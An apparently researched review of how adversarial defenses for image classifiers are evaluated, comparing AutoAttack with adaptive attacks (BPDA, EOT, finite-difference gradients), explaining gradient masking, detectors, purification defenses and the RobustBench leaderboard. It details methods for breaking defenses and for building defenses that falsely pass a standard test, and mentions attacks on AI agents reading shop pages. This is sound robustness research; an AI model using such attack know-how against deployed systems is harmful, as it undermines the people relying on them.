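Training for certification greatly reduces accuracy on harder datasets. At the usual bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reported a best certified accuracy of 33.1%, for a model that classified only 46.0% of unaltered images correctly. The model adversarially trained with unlabelled data classified 89.7% of unaltered images correctly and 59.5% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 6.1% at a bound of 1/255, using images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Croce and Hein's ImageNet test used a bound of 4/255.

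The two MNIST windows don't indicate how wide the missing ones would be. They come from an easy data set and from models trained to have tight bounds, while AutoAttack is most likely to be wrong on models with misleading gradients. This happened in the study with k-winners-take-all, where AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 18.5%, more than twice what remained after a longer run of Square Attack.

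### What changed in the ranking

The re-evaluation changed the ranking of the defenses, especially near the top. The next table lists the nine CIFAR-10 models with the highest reported robust accuracy at 8/255, with Mądry's model as a baseline. Ranks are out of the 25 models tested at that bound.

| Defense | Reported | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 1 | 36.5% | 17 |
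| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 66.9% | 2 | 26.9% | 22 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data, first paper | 62.5% | 3 | 59.5% | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 4 | 36.6% | 16 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 58.6% | 5 | 29.4% | 21 |
| Adversarial training stopped early | 58.0% | 6 | 53.4% | 4 |
| Adversarial training after pre-training on other data | 57.4% | 7 | 54.9% | 3 |
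| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.2% | 8 | 34.2% | 19 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data, second paper | 56.3% | 9 | 56.0% | 2 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 47.0% | 17 | 44.0% | 10 |

Adversarial training remained effective under AutoAttack, and the three best models all used data beyond the CIFAR-10 training set. Seven of the 25 models had higher reported robust accuracy than Mądry's model but scored below it under AutoAttack. Five of these are in the table, and the other two are the max-margin model and the adversarially trained version of the new-loss defense.

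Some models scored below the baseline without contradicting their papers' claims. "Fast" and "free" adversarial training were mainly meant to reduce the computation needed for training, and their reported figures were already slightly lower than Mądry's. The model from fast adversarial training scored 43.2%, less than a point below the baseline, and each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, so a difference that small means little. The models also differ in architecture, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

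Comparing AutoAttack figures can't prove that one model is more robust than another, because the figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy and one may be looser than the other. A certified accuracy is a lower bound, so it can prove this when it exceeds the other model's AutoAttack figure. The MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 93.32% is more robust on the test set than the other eight MNIST models, since AutoAttack reduced each of them to 92.83% or less. On CIFAR-10, the model with 33.1% certified accuracy is more robust at 8/255 than eight of the models that Croce and Hein tested, including both versions of bilateral adversarial training. The accuracies originally reported for those eight ranged from 15.5% to 66.9%, some of them at smaller perturbation bounds.

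### Scope and later citations

The study covers only image classifiers under the l∞ and l2 norms, and 36 of the 49 deterministic models are for CIFAR-10. Both ImageNet models come from the same software library. The sample contains no detectors, which reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. An attacker has to get past the detector as well as fool the classifier, and AutoAttack has no step for evading detection.

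Recent papers usually quote the results correctly but sometimes overinterpret them. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) correctly reports how many models had large falls in robust accuracy, but describes the 49 models as 49 defenses. The models come from 32 papers, several of which contributed more than one, so the failure rate per model is not the failure rate per defense.

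A more common mistake is to treat an AutoAttack figure as a property of the model. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 43.21% as the robust accuracy of the model from fast adversarial training, without naming the attack that produced it. The figure is an upper bound, and AutoAttack's upper bounds can be far too high. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that they are too high for defenses that give the classifier extra "dummy" classes. One such defense scored 58.61% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is more careful. It uses AutoAttack to rank 71 CIFAR-10 and 21 ImageNet models "to estimate their robustness".

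AutoAttack has no automatic convergence checks, although *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits it with them. APGD checks its progress only to decide whether to shorten its steps, and each run ends when its budget is used up, even if a longer run would find more adversarial examples.

The 2020 results also provide less support for figures on randomized models. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the "rand" version of AutoAttack for a network whose internal state starts at random. They name the attack and add other tests, including Square Attack and adversarial examples made on another network. Croce and Hein tested only six randomized models, from three papers, and had no certificate for any of them. Their study shows that averaging gradients can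 expose inflated claims about such models, but it doesn't show how close the resulting figures are to the models' true robust accuracy.

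## Defenses that pass the ensemble and fail against adaptive attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues submitted their paper on adaptive attacks to the NeurIPS conference. Two reviewers doubted its main claim, that every defense needs an attack designed for it, and offered AutoAttack as a counterexample, since it had just exposed many weak defenses without any adjustment. Tramèr and colleagues replied with three objections:

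- AutoAttack leaves some accuracy on defenses that their own attacks break completely.
- It works only on standard classifiers, which excludes detectors and several other designs.
- It is easy to build a weak defense that AutoAttack cannot break.

They still considered AutoAttack a strong baseline among attacks that do not adapt to the defense. They also noted that most of the defenses it had been tried on use adversarial training, which changes how a model learns but not how it classifies, so such models usually need no attack tailored to them.

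### The four defenses that both groups attacked

| Defense (CIFAR-10) | Originally reported | AutoAttack | Before the adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.5% | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, ordinary training | 40.8% | 18.2% | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 52.8% | 26.3% | 50% | 32% |
| New loss, no adversarial training | 31.4% | 0.0% | – | below 0.5% |
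| Diverse ensemble | 30.4% | 0.0% | 48% | 0% |

The two halves of the table are not always comparable. The k-winners-take-all figures come from different networks, and for the diverse ensemble, the adaptive attack used a bound of 0.01 while AutoAttack used 0.02.

AutoAttack did as well as the adaptive attacks on the last two defenses. In the published paper, Tramèr and colleagues write that AutoAttack only partly succeeds on two of the four defenses, while their own attacks break both completely. This is true of k-winners-take-all, but ME-Net kept 15% or 32% accuracy under their attack. In their reply to the reviewers, they named two more defenses on which they had beaten AutoAttack but gave no AutoAttack figures for them.

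### k-winners-take-all

Most networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This defense replaces it with a function that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

φ(a)ⱼ = aⱼ if aⱼ is among the k largest activations, otherwise 0

Suppose a layer has four units, k is 2, and the activations are 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50. The layer outputs 3.00, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third activation by 0.02, the layer outputs 3.00, 0, 2.02 and 0. Two outputs have changed by about 2, whereas with ReLU only the third would have changed, by 0.02.

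A network has many such layers, so its logits jump repeatedly as the image changes. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the correct logit and its closest rival along a random direction. Within a distance of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual bound of 8/255, the gap jumped between nearly flat stretches. The gradient gives the slope of the current stretch but not the jumps, which matter far more. The designers chose a discontinuous function to make gradients useless.

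The adaptive attack measures the slope over a wider area. At each step it draws random changes δ with a standard deviation σ of 8/255, and compares the loss on either side of the current image:

estimated slope = average of [ L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) ] · δ / (2σ²)

If upward jumps are more common on one side, the differences show it. (The formula in the paper's appendix has gradients in place of losses, probably by mistake, because the text describes finite differences and an average of gradients would still miss the jumps.) With 20,000 random changes per step and 100 steps, the attack reduced robust accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for an ordinarily trained network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone does much better than 0.16%, so adding k-winners-take-all made the network less robust.

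Croce and Hein tested a different network, for which the designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and the longer run of Square Attack reduced it to 8.0% on 500 images. Neither group ran both attacks on the same network, so comparing the 8.0% with the adaptive attack's 0% does not show how much the adaptive attack gained.

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested AutoAttack on an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model that they identify as the one reduced to 0.16% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 5.4%, so it found most of the adversarial examples. It did much worse on another adversarially trained version at the smaller bound of 4/255, where it left accuracy at 64.9%. A program that searches for a suitable attack reduced this to 17.7% when each attack could take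 up to 30 seconds per image.

Part of the difference in results comes from computation. The adaptive attack needs two million passes through the network per image, roughly 200 times AutoAttack's maximum. The longer Square Attack used no knowledge of the defense, and did better only because it made up to 100,000 queries, 20 times its usual budget. So k-winners-take-all is evidence that AutoAttack's fixed budget can be too small, as well as evidence for using adaptive attacks.

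### ME-Net and the use of a stand-in gradient

ME-Net deletes random pixels, fills the gaps by matrix estimation, and classifies the reconstructed image. An attacker must account for both the randomness and the reconstruction, which has no usable gradient.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with the reconstruction. Let f be the troublesome component, and let the classifier receive f(x) instead of x. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

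J_f(x)ᵀ · ∇L(f(x))

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f. BPDA runs the real f when it classifies the image, but replaces J_f with the derivatives of a smooth function g that behaves like f. If f returns something close to its input, the attacker can simply choose g(x) = x, whose matrix of derivatives is the identity. Rounding is the simplest example. A defense that rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 1/16 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and BPDA treats it as 1.

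ME-Net's original evaluation used BPDA but did not average the gradient over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack, accuracy was 35% for the ordinary model and 50% for the adversarially trained one. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step (EOT) lowered these to 15% and 32%.

If both groups tested the same networks, AutoAttack's 18.2% and 26.3% are therefore three points worse on one model and six points better on the other. The AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 images and have a standard error of more than a point, so the three-point difference means little. The ME-Net results do not support the claim that AutoAttack falls short of adaptive attacks.

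The 15% may be close to the true value. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and reconstruction and attacked the bare classifier, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on incomplete images had apparently made it somewhat robust. The adversarially trained version is more disappointing, because the same architecture keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone. The attack used during training was probably too weak to produce useful examples.

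BPDA requires the attacker to choose a stand-in for the defense's non-differentiable step, and the better choice can depend on the defense. Yao and colleagues compared three stand-ins in a 50-step APGD attack. On a defense that converts each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones, the identity left 18.5% accuracy and a small trained network left 3.7%. On a defense based on JPEG compression, the identity left 9.6% and the trained network 14.9%. To compare AutoAttack with their own method on such defenses, they first had to add BPDA to AutoAttack, because its gradient attacks would otherwise all have failed.

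### Detectors

Five of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke are detectors, including one for speech, and a sixth is meant to stop attacks that change only a few pixels. AutoAttack was not designed for any of these six, and its losses cover only the classifier.

One of these detectors, from "The Odds are Odd", adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. PGD attacks tend to produce adversarial examples that the model classifies with unusually high confidence, while FAB's lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the predicted class. The detector recognises both kinds, so it should easily detect AutoAttack's examples.

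The adaptive attack instead imitates an ordinary image. It picks an unaltered image x_t from another class and looks within the bound for an x′ that minimises

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z is the vector of logits. The classifier then treats x′ as a typical member of the wrong class. The designers had claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17% of these, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

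Yao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on three detectors, using a measure that accounts for rejected images. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that AutoAttack always fails on detectors.

| Detector | AutoAttack | Best attack found by the search program |
|---|---|---|
| Metzen and others (2017), at 4/255 | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Hu and others (2019), at 8/255 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Stutz and others (2020), at 0.03 | 77.6% | 26.9% |

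The detector in the second row is one of the thirteen, and AutoAttack comes within a few points of breaking it completely. In the third row, AutoAttack overstates robust accuracy by at least 50 points. An evaluator who has only the AutoAttack figure cannot tell which case applies.

### Building a defense that AutoAttack cannot break

Tramèr and colleagues explained to the reviewers how to build a defense that passes AutoAttack but fails against an adaptive attack. The method is to add a component that blocks gradients, such as very fine rounding, to a defense on which FAB and Square Attack do badly. APGD then fails as well, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it.

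The CIFAR-10 model with Jacobian regularisation could be turned into such a defense. Targeted APGD reduces its robust accuracy to 0.5%, while Square Attack leaves it at 71.4%. Rounding the model's logits very finely would change almost none of its decisions but would set every gradient to zero, which would disable APGD and FAB-T. AutoAttack should then measure about 71% for a model whose true robust accuracy is below 1%. Since 2021 the program has warned about zero gradients, so a careful user would notice the problem here, but a gradient that is misleading and not zero is harder to spot.

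Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced defenses of this subtler kind by placing a denoising network in front of a trained classifier. This front end is fully differentiable, and a skip connection adds the original image to the network's output, so the network only has to learn a correction. They froze the classifier and trained the front end adversarially for at most one pass through the data, with a learning rate of about one millionth. After training, the front end returned almost the same image it received.

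On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier with such a front end kept its 91% accuracy on unaltered images. With perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 88% under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but PGD with BPDA reduced it to 0%.

Square Attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 1%, so the full AutoAttack would have exposed its weakness. To prevent this, Boytsov and colleagues combined three such models and picked one at random for every query. Square Attack then compares losses that may come from different models, and accuracy under the attack was 74%.

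The results were most extreme when the classifier itself had been adversarially trained. The adaptive attack in the next table runs APGD on the classifier alone, then tries the resulting examples on the whole model. This works because the front end hardly changes the examples.

| Model | Training bound | Unaltered images | Gradient attacks | Plus Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
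| Single | 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Single | 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| Single | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Random ensemble | 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Random ensemble | 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| Random ensemble | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

All the attacks used a bound of 8/255 and 500 images, which gives 99% confidence intervals of 2.5 to 4.4 points for the last two columns. For the ensembles, Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack to the attacks from the "rand" version of AutoAttack, so the 90.8% comes from a more thorough test than the package recommends for randomized models.

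It may seem odd that a component which barely changes the image can ruin the gradient. But a function can stay close to its input while its slope varies wildly. Suppose a front end turns a pixel value x into

x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x)

The result never differs from x by more than 0.001. Its derivative is 1 + 10 · cos(10,000x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative for about 47% of values. An l∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would move this pixel value the wrong way almost half the time. BPDA instead treats the derivative as 1.

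Boytsov and colleagues did not show that their front ends work in exactly this way, but it would fit their training method. The classifier could not become more robust because it was frozen, and one way for the front end to make the PGD attack used in training fail was to spoil the gradient.

### Warnings that an evaluator should have noticed

AutoAttack detects that the ensemble is randomized and prints a message recommending the "rand" version, though Boytsov and colleagues call the message easy to miss. The advice doesn't help with this defense, because the "rand" version has only gradient attacks and would give 92.4%.

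The results contain clearer signs. Square Attack did far better than the gradient attacks on every model in the table, so running AutoAttack's attacks separately would have exposed the masking. The ranking of the model ensembles is also suspicious, because the one trained at the smallest bound looks the most robust under AutoAttack's attacks but is the least robust under the adaptive attack.

Boytsov and colleagues also raised the attack's bound to 1, which allows it to replace the image entirely. Any model should fail at that point, but the models with front ends still kept some accuracy under gradient attacks.

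Randomness alone did not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues built other random ensembles from three different architectures, without front ends. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 29%, 42% and 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of their members under PGD. AutoAttack failed only against ensembles that combined masked gradients, which stopped APGD, with random switching, which stopped Square Attack.

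### Defenses that clean the image first

Many newer defenses use purification, which tries to remove the adversarial change from an image before classifying it. Purification may use JPEG compression, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs the image, or a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it in many small steps.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked compression defenses on ImageNet. With a compressor called Hyperprior, the classifier got 78.7% of unaltered images right. PGD at 4/255 with the model's own gradients left accuracy at 78.8%, so it had essentially no effect. Replacing the compressor's gradient with random noise made no real difference, so the gradient must already have been useless. BPDA reduced accuracy to 10.9% using the identity and to 0.98% using a network trained to imitate the compressor. These tests used PGD instead of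 AutoAttack, but APGD and FAB would have depended on the same useless gradients.

Räber and colleagues found that compressors trained to produce realistic images were harder to attack, and they argue that this robustness is genuine. Their best-documented example, CRDR in its high-realism setting, kept 34.5% accuracy under the strongest attack in their main comparison, but that comparison used only ten PGD steps. In a separate test on 5,000 images, its accuracy fell from 36.1% with ten steps to 19.2% with 400. The low-realism setting fell to 7.7% in the same test, so the high-realism setting still has an advantage, although part of it comes from higher accuracy on unaltered images (62% against 46%).

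Diffusion models are harder to evaluate because they are random and slow. Räber and colleagues report that one such defense took over an hour to process 100 images on a single graphics card. At that speed, the "rand" version of AutoAttack would need about 80 hours for each image, because it makes 8,000 passes per image. In a small test, Räber and colleagues found that PGD at 8/255 left this defense with about 20% accuracy.

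BPDA with the identity is also less useful against diffusion defenses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that JPEG compression and simple filters return nearly the same image, whereas a diffusion model substantially changes even an unaltered one. If this form of BPDA fails on a diffusion defense, the likely reason is that the identity approximates the diffusion model poorly, and an evaluator should not count the failure as evidence of robustness.

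*AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies that found AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defenses, and one that found PGD with EOT more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with complete gradients, to compare its own diffusion defense with adversarial training. Such a comparison favours diffusion defenses if AutoAttack is accurate on adversarially trained models but too weak against diffusion defenses. The results in *NADD* (2026) fit that pattern, since its diffusion defense beats adversarial training under AutoAttack but trails it under PGD.

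Some designers even present blocked gradients as an advantage. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses an anti-aliasing step programmed to stop gradients from passing back to the attacker, and credits this with much higher accuracy under white-box attacks. But an attacker who has the code can rewrite that step or use BPDA, much as attackers did in 2020.

An attacker's knowledge of the defense also matters outside standard image classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defenses for AI agents that view online shop pages. When the attacker did not know about the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. An adaptive attack reduced these to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but for each defense the confidence intervals under the two attacks do not overlap.

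A related group of defenses runs an optimisation for each new input, adjusting the image or the model before the model answers. AutoAttack also prints a warning for these. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2022 study led by Croce that broke nine defenses of this type.

### Whether adaptation can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool will be able to evaluate every defense thoroughly. They support this with the informal principle that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed attack such as AutoAttack, but it is much less convincing against a program that examines the defense before deciding how to attack it.

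Yao and colleagues' search program partly automates the design of adaptive attacks. It combines known attacks, losses and changes to the model, such as BPDA or removing a layer, and tests the combinations on a small sample of images. On 10 of 24 defenses, it reduced robust accuracy to 3.0 to 50.8 points below AutoAttack's result. On five adversarially trained models, the difference was less than 0.1 points, which supports the view that such models rarely need an adaptive attack. The search is limited to the kinds of attack its designers included.

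Language-model agents can read a defense's code and write a new attack. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than halved the accuracy of 11 of 51 published defense implementations. Another, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same to 18 of 24 simplified implementations written for teaching. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so these counts are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

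## AutoAttack as the standard of the RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Its organizers, who include Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, run AutoAttack on every model they receive. If another attack, such as an adaptive one, lowers a model's accuracy further, they publish that result too. RobustBench grew out of an earlier leaderboard for AutoAttack alone, which they no longer maintain.

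### What it measures

Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020, when more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had left it unclear which defenses worked. An earlier site, RobustML, depended on volunteers to test published claims, and too few did. Two competitions at NeurIPS had deadlines, so they couldn't cover later defenses. RobustBench has no deadline and applies the same attack, AutoAttack, to every entry.

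RobustBench ranks models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under the l∞ norm, and on CIFAR-10 also under l2, all at the usual perturbation bounds. Separate rankings for common corruptions such as fog and blur use average accuracy on a fixed set of corrupted images, without AutoAttack or any other attack.

A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, and the organizers test the model themselves. Authors who send only their own AutoAttack result can get a provisional place, marked as unverified, and may lose it if they never send the model.

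### Three restrictions on the models

Entries must meet three conditions, which are meant to keep out defenses that stop standard attacks without being more robust.

A model on the leaderboard must in general have nonzero gradients with respect to the image. Without them, APGD and FAB-T have no direction to follow, and Square Attack is usually too weak to replace them. BPDA can restore a gradient, but it is hard to standardise because the evaluator has to choose a differentiable approximation for each defense. Croce and colleagues know of no competitive defense based on zero gradients alone.

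A model must also be deterministic. Attacks that average gradients over several runs often succeed against a randomized model, but not reliably. Randomness also makes the measurement ambiguous. If a model classifies an altered image correctly on 70% of runs, one evaluator may count the image as robust and another may not.

Finally, a model must not run an optimisation loop while it classifies. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or requires a great deal of computation, and attackers have usually had to design losses by hand for each defense.

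These conditions exclude ME-Net and the usual diffusion defenses. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable figures to covering more models. They intend to relax the conditions if someone develops a standard test that works for the excluded types of defense.

The leaderboard's conditions don't exclude models with misleading gradients. The k-winners-take-all model was designed to make gradients useless, but the leaderboard includes it because the model is deterministic and its gradients are not zero.

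The leaderboard accepts models with a certificate. One small CIFAR-10 network, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 32.24%, so AutoAttack's estimate is at most 0.40 points too high for this model. As with the certified MNIST models, this is weak evidence about networks that were not trained for certification.

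### The AutoAttack figure, the best known figure and the warning mark

Each l∞ entry lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any evaluation has found. Entries are ranked by the best known figure. A third column marks entries for which Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign that AutoAttack may be unreliable for them.

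The mark originated with the k-winners-take-all defense. Square Attack had improved on the gradient attacks by more than 10 percentage points against it, so the organizers reran Square Attack with 30 restarts, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

The next table counts the entries on the two CIFAR leaderboards as they stood in April 2026. The CIFAR-10 total includes one undefended network.

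| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 99 | 38 |
| Best known figure below AutoAttack's | 16 | 4 |
| – by 0.01 to 0.13 points | 11 | 3 |
| – by 0.37 points | 1 | 0 |
| – by more than 2 points | 4 | 1 |
| Marked as potentially unreliable | 2 | 0 |
| Reliability listed as "Unknown" | 32 | 6 |

The 11 smallest differences on CIFAR-10 come from three papers that also used MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-100, two of the small differences, 0.01 and 0.06 points, come from MALT, a newer attack that chooses its target classes differently.

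MixedNUTS accounts for the 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and for 0.11 on CIFAR-100. It mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one and correctly classifies 95.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.68% for the top-ranked model. When its designers tested it with a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture, its robust accuracy fell from 70.08% to 69.71%.

The two figures are equal for the other 83 CIFAR-10 entries, but this means only that the leaderboard has no lower result for them. Some may never have been tested with another strong attack, so AutoAttack overrates at least 16 models.

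The top CIFAR-10 model has a best known robust accuracy of 73.71%. It is a very large convolutional network adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The top CIFAR-100 model, trained with 50 million such images, has a best known robust accuracy of 42.66%.

For ImageNet, the table that Croce and colleagues publish with their software lists one robust accuracy per model, so it can't show how often other attacks beat AutoAttack. On the CIFAR data sets, the same table uses the best known figures. The leading ImageNet models are close together:

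| ImageNet model | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |

The organizers' example command for ImageNet uses 5,000 images. On a test set of that size, the first two models differ by six images, and each figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so their order is very weak evidence of which model is more robust.

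None of these rankings is a good guide to progress since 2024, because the newest papers in them date from that year.

### Five entries with large differences

Five entries on the two CIFAR leaderboards have a best known robust accuracy more than 2 percentage points below the AutoAttack figure. Four of them add a component to another model on the leaderboard.

| Entry | Data set | AutoAttack | Best known | Underlying model, best known | Marked |
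|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | – | yes |
| Stable Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | yes |
| MeanSparse, larger network | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | no |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | no |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% | no |

Stable Neural ODE adds a block that processes features by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the block seemed to raise robust accuracy by 4.7 points. But when the evaluators ran APGD on the underlying model and tested the full model on the resulting adversarial examples, the full model's robust accuracy fell below the underlying model's. Stable Neural ODE would rank fifth on the leaderboard instead of sixteenth if only the AutoAttack figure counted.

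The warning mark picked out the two entries with the largest differences and missed all three MeanSparse models.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is an operator that its designers insert next to the activation functions of a network that has already had adversarial training. For a feature with value a and average value μ, it returns

m(a) = μ if |a − μ| ≤ τ, otherwise a

where τ is a threshold. The designers argue that small variations around the average contribute little to ordinary accuracy but help an attacker, so removing them should make the network more robust.

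The operator also removes part of the gradient. Its derivative is 0 when a is within τ of the average and 1 when a is further away, and its output jumps at the threshold. Suppose μ is 1 and τ is 0.2. A feature with the value 1.15 produces an output of 1 and passes no gradient back to the image. Raising the feature to 1.21 would make the output jump to 1.21, but the attacker can't tell this from the gradient at 1.15.

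Features far from their average still pass on their gradients, so the gradient with respect to the image is incomplete but not zero. This would explain why the model could meet the first restriction and why the warning mark didn't appear. APGD was weaker than it should have been, but probably still much stronger than Square Attack.

The simplest form of BPDA treats the operator's derivative as 1 everywhere, which lets the attack push features that are within the threshold. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, both versions of APGD with BPDA lowered robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%.

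Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse led the network it was built on by 1.57 points, but with the BPDA result it trails by 0.61, and the unmodified network is first. The same reversal happened at the top of the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where MeanSparse had led by 2.11 points and now trails by 0.41. On ImageNet, the Swin-L version scored 59.64% under AutoAttack, slightly more than the unmodified model's 59.56%, and is now listed at 58.92%.

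The organizers list six MeanSparse models across all data sets and norms, and each has a lower robust accuracy than the model it modifies. This removes the evidence that the operator helps, but it doesn't prove that the operator does harm, since every figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy and some of the differences are small.

The AutoAttack column is still easy to mistake for the ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which measures how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, describes the larger MeanSparse network as "the most robust model" on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%. Its average accuracy on unaltered images for the ten most robust models, 93.65%, matches the average for the ten models with the highest AutoAttack figures, which include Stable Neural ODE. Selecting by best known figure gives 93.52%. The mistake therefore makes little difference to the study's conclusion about lost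 accuracy, but the study names the wrong model as the most robust.

### Whether defenses adapt to the test

A public ranking gives researchers a reason to look for whatever raises their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues foresaw that new defenses might overadapt to the attack, so they invite outside evaluations. Anyone who finds a lower robust accuracy can submit it through a standard form. In their software documentation, they describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

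Overadaptation can happen without intent to cheat. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a defense, each with a true robust accuracy of 70%, and AutoAttack overstates their accuracy by varying amounts between 0 and 2 points. If the team publishes the version with the highest score, it unknowingly selects the one whose accuracy AutoAttack overstates most, and the published figure will typically be about 71.8%.

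The leaderboard offers some evidence that this happens. Stable Neural ODE and MeanSparse each added a component to models that were already strong and gained between 1 and 5 points on the CIFAR leaderboards under AutoAttack. In all four cases the gain disappeared under another attack. However, the same pattern would appear if the designers had believed in their idea and trusted the standard test, and the figures don't let us tell whether they tried other versions first.

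Ordinary adversarially trained models show little sign of the problem. MultiTargeted lowered the figures of 11 such models by at most 0.13 points, and MALT lowered those of two others by even less. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because MultiTargeted works much like targeted APGD and is likely to miss many of the same adversarial examples. Adversarial training also usually relies on some form of PGD, so a model could in principle become better at resisting PGD-like attacks than other kinds.

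The "best known" column corrects AutoAttack's figure only for models that someone has tested with further attacks. This slightly disadvantages authors who do that testing themselves. MixedNUTS reports an adapted attack on its own model that lowered its figure by 0.37 points, while a rival model tested only with AutoAttack keeps its higher figure until someone else tests it further.

### The objection that the changes are easy to detect

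*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because it changes images so much that a simple detector would stop almost all of its attacks in practice. The paper also argues that results on small images may not carry over to larger ones.

They trained a standard WideResNet-28-10 network without any defense and attacked it with AutoAttack and five other methods. For each image, they computed the strength of its spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform, then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to tell altered images from unaltered ones. They measured the share of images on which the attack both fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. The table gives some of the results, with ImageNet reduced to 32 or 64 pixels a side.

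| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

AutoAttack and PGD are almost equally easy to detect, which suggests that detection depends more on the size of the changes than on anything particular to AutoAttack. Both attacks may use the whole bound and gain nothing by staying below it. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works, which is tiny on an undefended network. The detector did little better than guessing on examples from these two attacks.

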